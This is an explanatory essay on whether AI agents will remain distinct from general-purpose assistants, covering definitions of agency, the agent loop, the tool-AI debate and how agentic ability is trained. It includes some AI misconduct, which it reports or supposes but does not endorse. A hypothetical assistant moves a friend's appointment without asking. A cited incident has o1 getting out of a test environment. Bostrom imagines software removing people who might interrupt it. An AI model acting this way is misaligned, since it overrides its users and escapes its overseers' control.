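# Will AI agents stay a separate kind of system or become a feature of general-purpose assistants?

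## What the question means, and four ways an agent can be separate

An AI agent, as most people in the field now use the term, is a system built around a language model that works towards a goal in several steps and operates other software to do so. An AI assistant is a general-purpose product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, in which a person converses with a model. Since 2023 companies have mostly launched agents as products separate from their assistants, and have later merged many of them into those assistants. That may continue until agents are only a feature of assistants, or agents may remain a distinct kind of system. The answer depends on training, prices and law. It also depends on what "separate" means, because two products can share much of their underlying technology and still look unrelated to customers.

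The model is the neural network itself, a very large set of numbers (its weights) fixed in training. It takes in text and produces more text, but on its own it cannot open a web page or look at a clock. A tool call is model output, in a format that a program can read, that requests an action such as searching, running code or sending a message to a colleague. The harness is the program that receives the request and carries it out. It also manages the model's memory and controls when the work stops. An assistant is therefore always a model plus a harness, even if the harness does little more than pass messages back and forth.

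### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes an agent's working cycle in Codex, OpenAI's family of agents that write software. A user states a goal, which in Bolin's example is to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness puts this request in a prompt with standing instructions, the permissions that apply and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, in this case a call to print the README. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which may respond with another call. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message, which may report that the work is done or ask a question. The harness then returns control to the user.

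In Codex, every request to the model includes the full conversation so far, or a condensed version once it grows too long for the model to take in. Codex therefore looks like one worker on one job because the harness keeps a record of the conversation. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls or none at all, in which case it is a chat reply.

Anthropic draws a fairly sharp distinction between "agents", in which the model directs its own process and tool use, and "workflows", in which programmers have coded the path in advance. This distinguishes two ways of building software, but it does not separate agents from assistants, because an assistant whose model chooses its own searches already counts as an agent.

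### A bicycle ride

An everyday exchange in OpenAI's announcement *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (6 August 2026) shows the difficulty. A user asks whether they can cycle from San Francisco's Mission district to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. The assistant says yes, because the day's forecast shows almost no rain, but tells them to expect a headwind and bring a light layer. It then shows a weather panel and offers to monitor the evening forecast and send an alert if rain appears. The user neither accepts nor declines, mentions leaving at about 5:30, and gets a short update.

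OpenAI printed the exchange to show off tighter chat answers, beside a wordier reply from the older GPT-5.5 Instant, which also used the forecast but made no offer to watch it. The post gives only the visible replies, so the machinery behind them is a matter of inference. Presumably the first answer took one trip round the loop, with a request to a weather service. (The tools in Bolin's Codex example happen to include a weather service too.)

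If the user had said yes, the harness would have had to restart the loop at intervals without a new message, fetch the forecast, and either do nothing or send the alert. To go beyond OpenAI's example, suppose the forecast turns to rain at four o'clock. The assistant, which has access to the user's calendar, finds a 6:30 meeting with a friend at the beach and moves it to the next day without asking.

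Most people would call the system at the end of this story an agent, and few would call it one at the start, but it is hard to say where the change happened. If the border is the first tool call, any assistant with web search is an agent. If it is the first action without a new message from the user, a timer that checks one number and sends one alert qualifies, although it does less than many single chat replies. The first change to something outside the conversation is a better candidate, because the friend's evening changed even though the friend never dealt with the assistant. But a user can also request that change in one sentence, and the system can make it with a single call and almost no planning. A system can also meet one of the last two criteria without the other, since a rain alert can be sent unprompted without changing anything outside the conversation, and a calendar event can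 be changed only because the user asked.

### Definitions by degree

Some researchers accept this and define agency as a matter of degree. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination, instead of giving a yes-or-no definition. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if designed or trained for a particular quantifiable objective, and long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time. In their example of a literature review, a person using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and compiles the document,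 while a more agentic system does all of this when given the topic.

On this account, the system in the beach ride example becomes more agentic with each step, but unevenly. Directness stays low through the forecast and the alert, because the cyclist still decides what to do, and jumps when the system moves the appointment. Underspecification also rises sharply at that point, since nobody told the system that rescheduling was a way to help. Goal-directedness hardly changes, because the same model is used throughout. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but in their view these robots lack agency because their actions affect only what they are meant to affect. An unattended rain alert seems much like these robots.

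A second account from the same year, the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, makes reliability part of the measure. It defines "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments under limited direct supervision. The components are the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability and independent execution. The paper treats agenticness as a property, not a category, and sees no clear line between "agents" and a system like GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, although its introduction does distinguish agentic systems from question-answering models. If the cyclist's assistant moves the wrong appointment half the time, Shavit and colleagues would consider it less agentic because it does not dependably achieve the goal, but its impact would be just as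 direct by Chan and colleagues' measure. Arguably, the wrongly moved appointments are the ones to worry about.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, go furthest towards measurement, with scales from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy (causal effect on the environment), goal complexity and generality. They score real systems, which allows a direct comparison between a chatbot and a tool-user:

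| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, no tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The plain chatbot scores above zero on every scale, and the tool-using system scores one step higher on three of them and the same on the fourth. These scores are the two authors' judgements, so one-point differences are weak evidence. Their efficacy scale also fits the calendar step poorly, because it divides environments into simulated ones, ones that a system can influence only through people, and physical ones. An online calendar that software edits directly is none of these. Their more useful observation for this question is that the profile of one underlying model may vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. If so, knowing the model is not enough to tell how agentic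 a system is.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier graded accounts, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, but sets thresholds for what counts as an agent. Among other things, a system must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and be able to choose its tools. Answering a question about the forecast would not qualify, and Staufer and colleagues explicitly separate ordinary web search in ChatGPT and Claude from browser agents because it is mainly retrieval and summary. Watching the weather would not qualify either, because it only involves reading. Moving the appointment would qualify on these points, because the system fetches the forecast, reads the calendar and changes the entry. The threshold of three is a convention, and the test applies to what a system can do rather than what it did on one occasion.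 Of the 30 products in the index, 12 are "chat applications with agentic tools", so chat applications make up two-fifths of a list intended to cover agents.

### Definitions by kind

Other writers sort systems into types. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) describes three. Generative AI produces text or images on request, an "AI agent" is a single system that uses tools and step-by-step reasoning to complete well-defined tasks, and "agentic AI" consists of several specialised agents that divide a larger job and coordinate. *Distinguishing Autonomous AI Agents from Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Bansod, 2025) makes the same distinction between one agent and many, and adds that an individual agent is specialised in a domain and not built for general problem-solving. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) compares the types in tables, where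 generative AI does not plan and only reacts to a prompt, an AI agent carries out tasks when something triggers it, and agentic AI starts, monitors and pursues goals on its own.

These definitions classify the bicycle ride differently. For Sapkota and colleagues, it involves an AI agent from the first weather look-up but never becomes agentic AI, even when the appointment moves, because only one system is at work. In the tables of Haque and colleagues, using a live forecast rules out generative AI, which they describe as unable to interact with tools. The unprompted offer to monitor the evening fits their description of agentic AI on autonomy, but the lack of a second agent disqualifies it on coordination. Under Bansod's criterion of specialisation, no step is the work of an AI agent, because ChatGPT is a general assistant. That criterion is hard to reconcile with his own leading example,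 Anthropic's Computer Use, in which the general-purpose Claude model operates a screen, mouse and keyboard for anything from filling in forms to testing software.

These taxonomies draw a real engineering distinction between one agent and several, because agents working together can fail in ways that one cannot, for instance by passing errors along or pursuing conflicting goals. But the dispute about assistants is not about the number of agents. The vocabulary also remains unsettled. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review from July, compiles the attributes that 21 scholarly works give to agentic AI, and fewer than half of those works list coordination among several agents.

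The graded accounts fit the example better, and they suggest distinguishing agentic behaviour from agents. Agentic behaviour is the pursuit of a goal over several steps, by choosing actions and reacting to their results, and it comes in degrees. An agent is a system that someone sells or deploys mainly for that behaviour. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends largely on how a company presents it, which can change quickly even if the system's behaviour does not.

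### Four senses of "separate"

Even if no natural border divides agents from assistants, the two can still be separate in how they are built, sold, tested or regulated. In each of these four areas, an observer could tell whether agents have stayed separate or become a feature of assistants.

| Where to look | Agents are absorbed if | Agents are separate if |
|---|---|---|
| Model | chat and agentic work run on the same underlying network, whatever extra training came later | agentic work runs on a network trained for it, which the assistant does not use |
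| Tuned version (a variant with extra training for one use) | the same variant answers questions and carries out long tasks | the developer keeps one variant for conversation and another for agentic work |
| Product | agentic behaviour is available in the ordinary conversation, under the same name and subscription | the user must open, select or buy something else |
| Tests and rules | one set of tests and obligations covers the assistant, including what it does over many steps | developers, auditors or lawmakers treat agentic use as an object of its own |

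The answers can differ from row to row. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, which also power the best-known assistants. That points to absorption in the first row, even though the index could list the agents as separate products. Names are weak evidence in the second row, because OpenAI uses the name GPT-5.6 Sol for both a chat-tuned version and a different version in its Work and Codex products. A developer's explicit statement would be better evidence, as would a system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) that covers both uses of one variant.

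Products can be classified by what the user has to do. If the assistant offers a rain alert and the user only has to say "yes", the behaviour belongs to the assistant, but not if the user must install another application. A button or tab in the same window falls in between, and two careful observers might well score it differently.

The last row is the easiest to misread. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 systems. This could mean that developers think their general tests already cover agentic use, or that nobody has tested agentic use at all. Only the first would be absorption, so general tests count as evidence of it only if they put the system through long runs of tool calls. Rules can also depend on a system's permission level, meaning whether it may only read, may act after approval, or may act alone. Under such a rule, the moved appointment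 would draw scrutiny whether the product is called an assistant or an agent. Responsibility may also vary, since Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer of a model from the deployer who connects it to tools and offers it to users. OpenAI is both in the cycling example. When another firm builds the harness, the developer's tests of the model cannot cover a calendar connection that the firm adds afterwards.

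## Theoretical arguments for and against a lasting divide

Years before anyone could buy an AI assistant or agent, writers on AI risk argued about whether advanced systems should advise or act. Most were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine at least as capable as a person at most intellectual work, and wanted to know which design would be safer. Their arguments still bear on whether agents will stay separate, because each rests on a claim about how easily one kind of system turns into the other, or about which kind people will prefer. In this literature, a "tool AI" is a whole system that only supplies information. The term doesn't refer to the tools, such as a weather service, that a model uses through tool calls.

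### Tool AI and its critics

The standard statement of the idea is Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that hoped to make AGI safe. He thought the institute had neglected software like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

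He describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both begin by calculating, from existing data, which action would most increase some quantity, such as the chance of arriving on time. A tool then displays the result, with its likely consequences and some alternatives. An agent carries the action out. The argument built on this runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligent choice consists of considering possible actions and scoring them before carrying any of them out.
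2. Programmers can separate the scoring from the execution, and in almost all existing software they already have.
3. They can therefore replace the execution with a display and keep the intelligence.

He concluded that a tool-AGI is possible, that it would be far safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful, and that it should be the default picture of AGI. He called the first premise an intuition and said he was not highly confident in it.

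If programmers can take the execution step out, as the second premise holds, they can also put it back. An assistant that tells the cyclist "moving your 6:30 meeting to tomorrow would keep you both dry" is a tool, and one that moves the meeting is an agent, but both do the same calculation and differ only in what they are permitted to do. Karnofsky noted that IBM's Watson had run in an "agent mode" on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and could as easily have displayed its candidate answers with their scores. His argument therefore suggests that tools and agents will be separate modes, but it gives hardly any reason to expect them to be separate models.

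He also addressed the objection that a tool needs data and that gathering data is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more, perhaps with a few safe, pre-set actions such as queries to a Google service. People could later drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. This seems a sensible way to run such a system, but it is also a way for a tool to become an agent gradually, with a good reason for each change.

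Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), answering for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that tool AI would need most of the same components as an agent: a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants, a method of searching for plans, and a way to explain them. He did not claim that tool AI was impossible or even the wrong choice. Google Maps cannot check every route, and a general planner certainly cannot check every plan, so the options the user sees depend on which plans the search method generates most readily.

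The system's explanation of its proposals is also a problem. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, the user may have no way to check how the protein folds. Designers could reward the system for making itself understood, but then its output is optimised for an effect on the user's mind, which is uncomfortably close to manipulation. *Tools versus agents*, a post from the same debate, gives a starker example in which a system asked to prevent human suffering proposes two plans, killing all humans and curing all diseases. A person would presumably reject the first plan if they read the summary and it described the plan accurately.

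These arguments are about safety, and they bear on whether agents will stay separate mainly through the claim about shared machinery. Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's belief that most software makes suggestions. He replied that most software acts without asking: a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. Suggestion software looks typical because it is the part that people see. In his view, designers weigh the drawbacks of human advice against its benefits and usually decide that the software should not ask.

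That seems right for his examples, but in all of them the decisions are small and frequent, and the engineers who designed the system settled in advance what counts as a good result. Nobody has a personal view about memory allocation, whereas moving a friend's appointment depends on preferences that only the people involved know.

*Tools want to become agents* gives a shorter argument that advice itself leads to agency. It starts from a tool whose job is to find the best plan within its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better than anything else the owner has, so the best plan will often be to let the AI do the work. ChatGPT's offer to watch the evening forecast is a mild real example, since the most useful advice to the cyclist included a proposal that the assistant do something. The argument shows why a good adviser would often recommend that it be given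 the work, but it leaves open whether the owner would agree.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses four categories instead of two. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. The fourth category, tools, differs from the others mainly in not being goal-directed. An assistant is an oracle when it reports the weather forecast, a genie when it sets an alert on request, and a sovereign, in a modest way, when it moves an appointment unasked. Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 15*, her reading-group notes on the chapter, that an AI with an office job would also count as a sovereign.

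According to those notes, Bostrom thought the line between genies and sovereigns was thin, since either could describe its plan before acting, and that each type could more or less emulate the others. An oracle can supply the blueprint for whatever a genie would build, and a sovereign can confine itself to answering questions. The types therefore differ as approaches to control but have about the same ultimate capability. This supports the view that one system could serve in several roles, although systems with the same ultimate capability may still differ in cost and speed in everyday use.

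Grace adds two scales that are easier to apply to products: how far a system acts on its own preferences, and how much say people continue to have in what it does. She regards them as rough substitutes, because the less a person directs a machine, the more it must direct itself. Oversight can vary from one request to the next without any change to the model.

Bostrom was also wary of relying on tools for hard problems. He imagined software that searches for any solution meeting a formal criterion and plans its own search, starting by acquiring more computers and removing people who might interrupt. If powerful tools would contain agent-like planning anyway, he thought, it might be better to build an agent openly so that programmers could see its goals. This argument depends on an open-ended task and a very capable search process. Google Maps has neither, and the argument includes no threshold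 of ability above which an ordinary assistant would start planning like an agent.

### Branwen's economic argument

The fullest case against a lasting divide is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay, with later additions, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools because they will be more valuable to their users and more intelligent. "Want" in the title refers to pressures on the people who build and use tool AIs.

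His economic argument has three premises. A person who must approve or carry out each action slows the process down. As the AI improves, that person contributes less and eventually makes the results worse. People want the outcome, and advice is only a substitute for it. He infers that users will systematically prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse.

Branwen supports the claim about delay with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In his example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

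Human approval takes up a larger share of the total time as models get faster. If a model works for nine minutes and a person then spends one minute approving the result, approval takes a tenth of the time. If the next model is ten times as fast, its work takes 54 seconds but approval still takes 60, so approval now takes more than half of the time and the whole process is only about five times as fast. An owner who barely noticed the approval step before now has a strong reason to remove it.

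This calculation assumes that the work stops while the person decides, but often it need not. A model can start on another task, or collect twenty small questions and ask them together, in which case the scarce resource is human attention. The delay also depends heavily on how often approval is needed. One minute a day is about 0.2 per cent of an eight-hour day. Grace observes that a daily check would add little delay if the system did a vast amount of work in between, while approval of every internal decision could be ruinously slow.

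Branwen supports the claim that people eventually add nothing with the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, the players were not necessarily grandmasters, and they chose among moves suggested by several programs. By about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and since then people have mostly just prepared openings. He also mentions drivers who follow their navigation systems so habitually that they can no longer judge the directions.

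A chess program can take over the whole decision because everyone agrees what winning is and the human partner wants only to win. But when someone chooses a school for a child or words a condolence letter, that person supplies part of the standard for judging the result, and a better program does not remove the need for that contribution. The program might learn to predict the person's choice, but some people would still want to make it themselves.

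The premise about outcomes has the same weakness. Branwen says that we want to be at our destination, not to get good advice about a route. That holds for driving, but for much of what people ask an assistant, the answer is the outcome they want, as with a student who asks for an explanation of a proof or the cyclist who asked about rain. Branwen concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and claims only that the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

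### Branwen's learning argument

Branwen's other argument, which he considers more important, is that a system will learn more from the same resources if it can choose what to look at, what to compute and what to try next. This is because data and computation vary enormously in value. A thousandth photograph of a dog, for example, improves an image classifier very little. Such choices are actions, and a system can learn to make them through reinforcement learning, which trains it by rewarding good results. He concludes that the most intelligent systems will be agents, even at jobs that look like pure prediction.

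A learner that chooses its own data points can need far fewer labels than one given random points. Suppose points lie on a line from 0 to 1, with one class below an unknown cut-off and another above it. With random points, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels to locate the cut-off to within ε. If it chooses the points, it can test the middle of the remaining interval each time, halving the interval with every label, and needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten labels instead of a thousand. Branwen cites theoretical results with this pattern from a survey of active learning, and stresses that they concern toy problems.

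He then identifies choices that software can make at almost every level of machine learning. A network can attend to parts of its input and skip the rest, or compute for longer on a hard case. During training, software can choose which examples to use and how large each adjustment should be. It can ask for new data or search over designs for the network itself. At the outermost level, it can act on the world and observe what happens, which matters most where fixed data contain no successes to learn from. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip an object, so it has to try its best guess, learn from the failure and try again. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

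"Action" means very different things in these examples, so they establish less than they seem to. Attention is a calculation inside the network, and every chat model built on the transformer design uses it. Selecting training examples affects nothing outside the training run. By Chan and colleagues' measure, a system with all of these abilities could still have no direct impact on the world. A developer can also train a system through action and deploy it as an adviser, just as a player could use AlphaGo to suggest moves and place the stones by hand. The learning argument therefore gives strong reason to expect that developers will train capable systems through action, but much weaker reason to expect that they will let those systems act after training.

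Language models complicate it further. They acquired a surprising range of abilities by predicting fixed text, without choosing their data or trying anything out, so passive learning went further than the robot arm example would suggest. Branwen draws a different conclusion in a later addition to the essay. He argues that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents convincingly because people had written much of its training text in pursuit of goals, and that imitating agents is already a form of reinforcement learning. Both readings seem fair. If he is right, a developer may get agentic behaviour from a predictor without aiming for it, which again makes separate models less likely.

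*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven and behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model getting out of a test environment to fix a broken test. The incident shows resourcefulness, but the testers had already given the model a task and the means to act, so it is better evidence of how a model behaves inside an agent loop than of such a loop arising by itself.

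Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent's best strategy is at least as good as a tool's, and better whenever actions beyond communicating help. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always choose to communicate and take no other action.

This is mathematically sound if, as he states, the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. But the inequality compares the best possible strategies, while buyers choose among trained systems with prices and failure rates. A bank might reasonably pay more for software that cannot move money than for software that can but nearly always refrains. Also, if an agent can do a tool's job by choosing not to act, one system can serve both purposes, which is an argument for merging the two rather than for tools disappearing.

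How much of the case survives depends on the task:

| Step in the argument | Strong for | Weak for |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval is the bottleneck | fast trading, long runs of small steps | single decisions, or approvals that overlap with other work |
| The person adds little or does harm | chess, adjusting a car's fuel mix | choices that depend on the person's own preferences |
| The user wants the outcome | reaching a destination, finding a photograph | explanations, second opinions, conversation |
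| Acting brings in valuable data | gripping objects, playing Go | translating a text that the user has supplied |
| Exploration repays its cost | games and simulations | rare, slow or dangerous outcomes |

### Drexler's services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler's favourite example is also translation, but he reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a large collection of bounded services could provide general capability. People value AI for the tasks it performs, and AI research itself consists of tasks that developers can automate piece by piece. Drexler therefore expects the collection to eventually include a service that creates new ones. The collection could then meet any demand that a general agent could, so the agent would add difficulty and risk without offering anything uniquely valuable.

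On Drexler's account, a translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics, but its task ends when the text is translated. Training it for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on the text, and the task doesn't require long-term plans or the ability to redesign itself. Drexler also separates the development of a system from its use, so developers can pool experience from millions of miles of driving and then release a stable product that they have tested in advance. This separation offers a way to accept much of Branwen's argument about learning while keeping the learning out of the deployed system.

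Drexler counts agents as one class of service and expects developers to produce stable agents for particular tasks. He sees no need for a general agent that keeps transforming itself and pursues open-ended goals. He distinguishes bounded from unbounded work, and a program that books a flight and then stops is doing bounded work, even though it acts. Branwen, who includes the report in his links, summarises it as predicting that narrow tool AI will win economically despite the benefits of agency, which is not quite right.

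Bostrom had raised the main objection five years earlier, in a passage that Branwen quotes. He argued that a modern economy has too many different tasks for anyone to write special-purpose software for all of them, and that some would change before the work was finished. Software that can learn new tasks by itself would be far more useful. Drexler's service for creating services is an answer to this, and arguably a good one, but the system is still general, because the collection of services as a whole now does what Bostrom wanted from a general intelligence.

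Someone or something must also decide which services to call, and Drexler says that some services will coordinate others. A coordinator that accepts any request, picks a service, examines the result and picks another shows agentic behaviour as defined earlier, and a customer would probably call it an assistant. Drexler does say that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study.

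The evidence for his view is mixed so far. He expected broad systems to coordinate narrower ones, but nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined use one of three general model families, and the same model can write code and translate a letter. Specialised models have not become the norm. But he described services by what they do and left open how developers build them, so a single model running many bounded services would still fit his account of products.

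### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make the most developed recent proposal for keeping agents a separate class of system. Their central premise is that the gravest danger comes from combining great intelligence with agency. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's goals, its intelligence and the range of actions open to it. They argue that a system can understand the world without acting on it, so developers can have much of the benefit of advanced AI without the agency.

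Their "Scientist AI" would have one component that generates theories to explain the observed data and another that answers questions by estimating probabilities in the light of those theories. The paper explains this without equations, but the underlying idea is standard Bayesian prediction:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

A Scientist AI would average the predictions of competing theories, giving more weight to those that have held up better. If one theory of tonight's weather has a weight of 0.7 and gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, and its only rival has a weight of 0.3 and gives 60 per cent, the answer is 25 per cent. Present-day chat models learn to write what a person might write or would like to read, whereas a Scientist AI would treat what people write as one more thing to explain.

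A prediction can still influence the world, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. They foresee the system helping human scientists, supporting research into safer superintelligent systems, and acting as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if it estimates that the probability of harm is too high.

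One objection is that a developer could turn any good predictor into an agent by running it in the loop that Bolin describes in Codex and asking it at each turn which action would best achieve a goal. The paper acknowledges this in almost the same terms, and warns that someone might do it for military or economic reasons. It argues that preventing this will require guardrails based on the Scientist AI itself, security around access to it, and laws.

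That answer is a substantial concession, because it means the system's lack of agency would depend on who controls it and what they permit, much as tool mode did for Karnofsky. Anyone with free access could add the loop, so the lack of agency would not be a permanent property of the system's weights. The paper's technical safeguards address the separate problem of agency arising unintentionally inside the predictor.

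The objection may also conflict with Branwen's argument about learning. If a simple loop turns a predictor into an excellent agent, then agents need little special training, which somewhat weakens his claim that systems must learn from the results of their own actions. If he is right, a predictor in a loop would be a mediocre agent, and fewer people would bother to convert one. A critic who uses both arguments at full strength against a separate class needs to explain how they are compatible.

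Non-agentic systems can serve as guardrails that check the actions agents propose, a role that grows with the number of agents. One reason to train a guardrail separately is that its checks are more useful if it does not share the agent's aims or faults. The agent and its guardrail might still sit behind one conversation window, so that users would see a single assistant even though the models were separate.

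### Winning is not the same as leaving nothing else

Bengio and colleagues accept that commercial and military rivalry is already selecting for more agentic and autonomous systems, and they say that only global coordination can settle such contests. Drexler partly disagrees, because he thinks competition gives little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Still, an advocate of non-agentic AI can accept nearly everything in Branwen's economic argument.

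Such an advocate has to reject a different claim, that no separate class of non-agentic systems can survive beside agents. An advantage for agents does not by itself establish this claim. The claim would follow if the advantage extended to almost every task, if agents cost no more than simpler systems when answering simple questions, and if no customer or regulator insisted on a system that cannot act. The relative costs have to be measured. The other two conditions fail in at least some of the cases above, such as when people want an explanation for its own sake or value a check because it is independent.

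Pocket calculators, which Bostrom treats as narrow superhuman oracles, show that the two claims are only loosely connected. Software that acts on its own calculations does far more economic work than any calculator, yet there is still a small market for pocket calculators. Most people who need a calculator probably use the one on their phone instead of a separate device.

Agentic behaviour could become an ordinary feature of assistants. It would be enough for one model to answer questions and carry out long tasks about as well as two specialised models, at a price that left no reason to keep both.

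## How agentic ability is trained, and whether one model serves both uses

Most of the agents that appeared in 2023 used ordinary chat models. Programmers wrote the sequence of steps, and the model supplied the text for each one. A company that builds agents this way can add or remove an assistant's agentic behaviour by editing a script, so it has little reason to keep a second model. Developers have since trained much of this behaviour, including the ability to carry out long tasks, into the model's weights. They therefore have to decide whether the same weights should also answer everyday questions.

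### From scripts to trained ability

Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey from October of that year, call the two approaches "pipeline-based" and "model-native". They describe a model as a policy, π_θ, which gives the probability of each possible output in each situation. The θ stands for the weights. In a pipeline, the agent's action is

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

where f_pipeline is the hand-written logic, or the prompt, that controls what happens to the model's output. In a model-native agent there is no such wrapper, and the agent's policy is simply the model's own:

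π_agent ≡ π_θ

Planning shows the difference most clearly. In an early system called LLM+P, a separate program made the plan from a formal description of the problem. Later, developers prompted the model to write out its reasoning step by step ("chain of thought") or to explore several lines of reasoning ("tree of thought"). Sang and colleagues still count these as pipelines, because the procedure comes from outside the model. They date model-native planning from OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and from DeepSeek's R1. Rewarding R1 for the final outcome was enough to produce planning, which greatly reduced the need for people to supervise each step.

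A script that searches, reads and then writes will start writing even if the search found nothing, unless its programmer planned for that case. A trained model can try another query, because in training it earned more reward when it recovered from an empty search.

For tool use, the survey starts with single function calls, in which the model wrote one request and the surrounding software carried it out. ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, extended this to many steps by having the model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. OpenAI's o3 then learned in training when and how to call tools as part of its reasoning. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, generated large numbers of artificial tool-use runs to train its K2 model, then trained the model in several stages that included reinforcement learning.

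Trained tool use is as old as scripted tool use. In 2021, a year before ReAct, OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-based browser. It learned first by imitating people who used the same browser, and then from human judgements of its answers. Toolformer, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, learned from ordinary text into which the model had inserted calls to tools such as a calculator. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict. Training models on whether they completed a long task successfully is newer.

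Memory has moved into the model least. Pipelines handle it by summarising a long conversation and putting the summary back in the prompt, or by storing past exchanges in a database and retrieving the relevant ones. Sang and colleagues describe several model-native alternatives. Qwen-2.5-1M was trained on long synthetic texts so that it could take in far more at once. MemAct makes memory management a tool call, so the model controls when information is stored or retrieved. MemoryLLM keeps internal memory values that it updates as it processes text.

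Commercial products such as Codex still rely heavily on the harness for this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) attributes part of that model's progress on long tasks to "context compaction", which condenses the record as it grows. ChatGPT also keeps a separate memory for each account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which would be hard if the memories were stored in weights that millions of accounts share.

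The equation π_agent ≡ π_θ is an idealisation, because even a model that plans its own work still needs a harness. But the harness can be much simpler than before, which makes it easier to use one model in a chat window, a programming tool and a phone app.

Users may not notice which approach a company has chosen. Google and OpenAI sold similar-looking agents called "Deep Research", which search repeatedly and then write a report. Google's came first, and Sang and colleagues say that its early versions ran on a carefully engineered pipeline. Only OpenAI's depended on a model made for the job, which the company had fine-tuned from o3.

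### The training objective

People could in principle teach a model long tasks by demonstrating them. For a research report, someone would have to record every search, page read and change of plan, thousands of times. Sang and colleagues consider this too expensive and often infeasible. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for these recordings because the trainer only has to judge the result.

Suppose the user makes a request *q*. At step *t* the model produces an output a_t, which is either a tool call or a final message, and after each tool call it receives an observation o_t, such as a weather forecast. The whole run is called a trajectory:

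τ = (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T)

A reward R(τ) measures how well the run went. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average reward over many requests and many attempts:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Writing h_t for everything in the prompt before step *t*, the probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor:

P(τ | q) = π_θ(a₁ | h₁) × P(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × π_θ(a₂ | h₂) × … × π_θ(a_T | h_T)

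The π_θ factors depend on the weights. The others describe the outside world, and no change to the weights will alter how a weather service responds to a given request. When the trainer works out which direction to adjust the weights, the outside factors therefore drop out:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) × Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)]

In words, training makes the model's outputs more likely in proportion to the reward of the runs in which they occurred.

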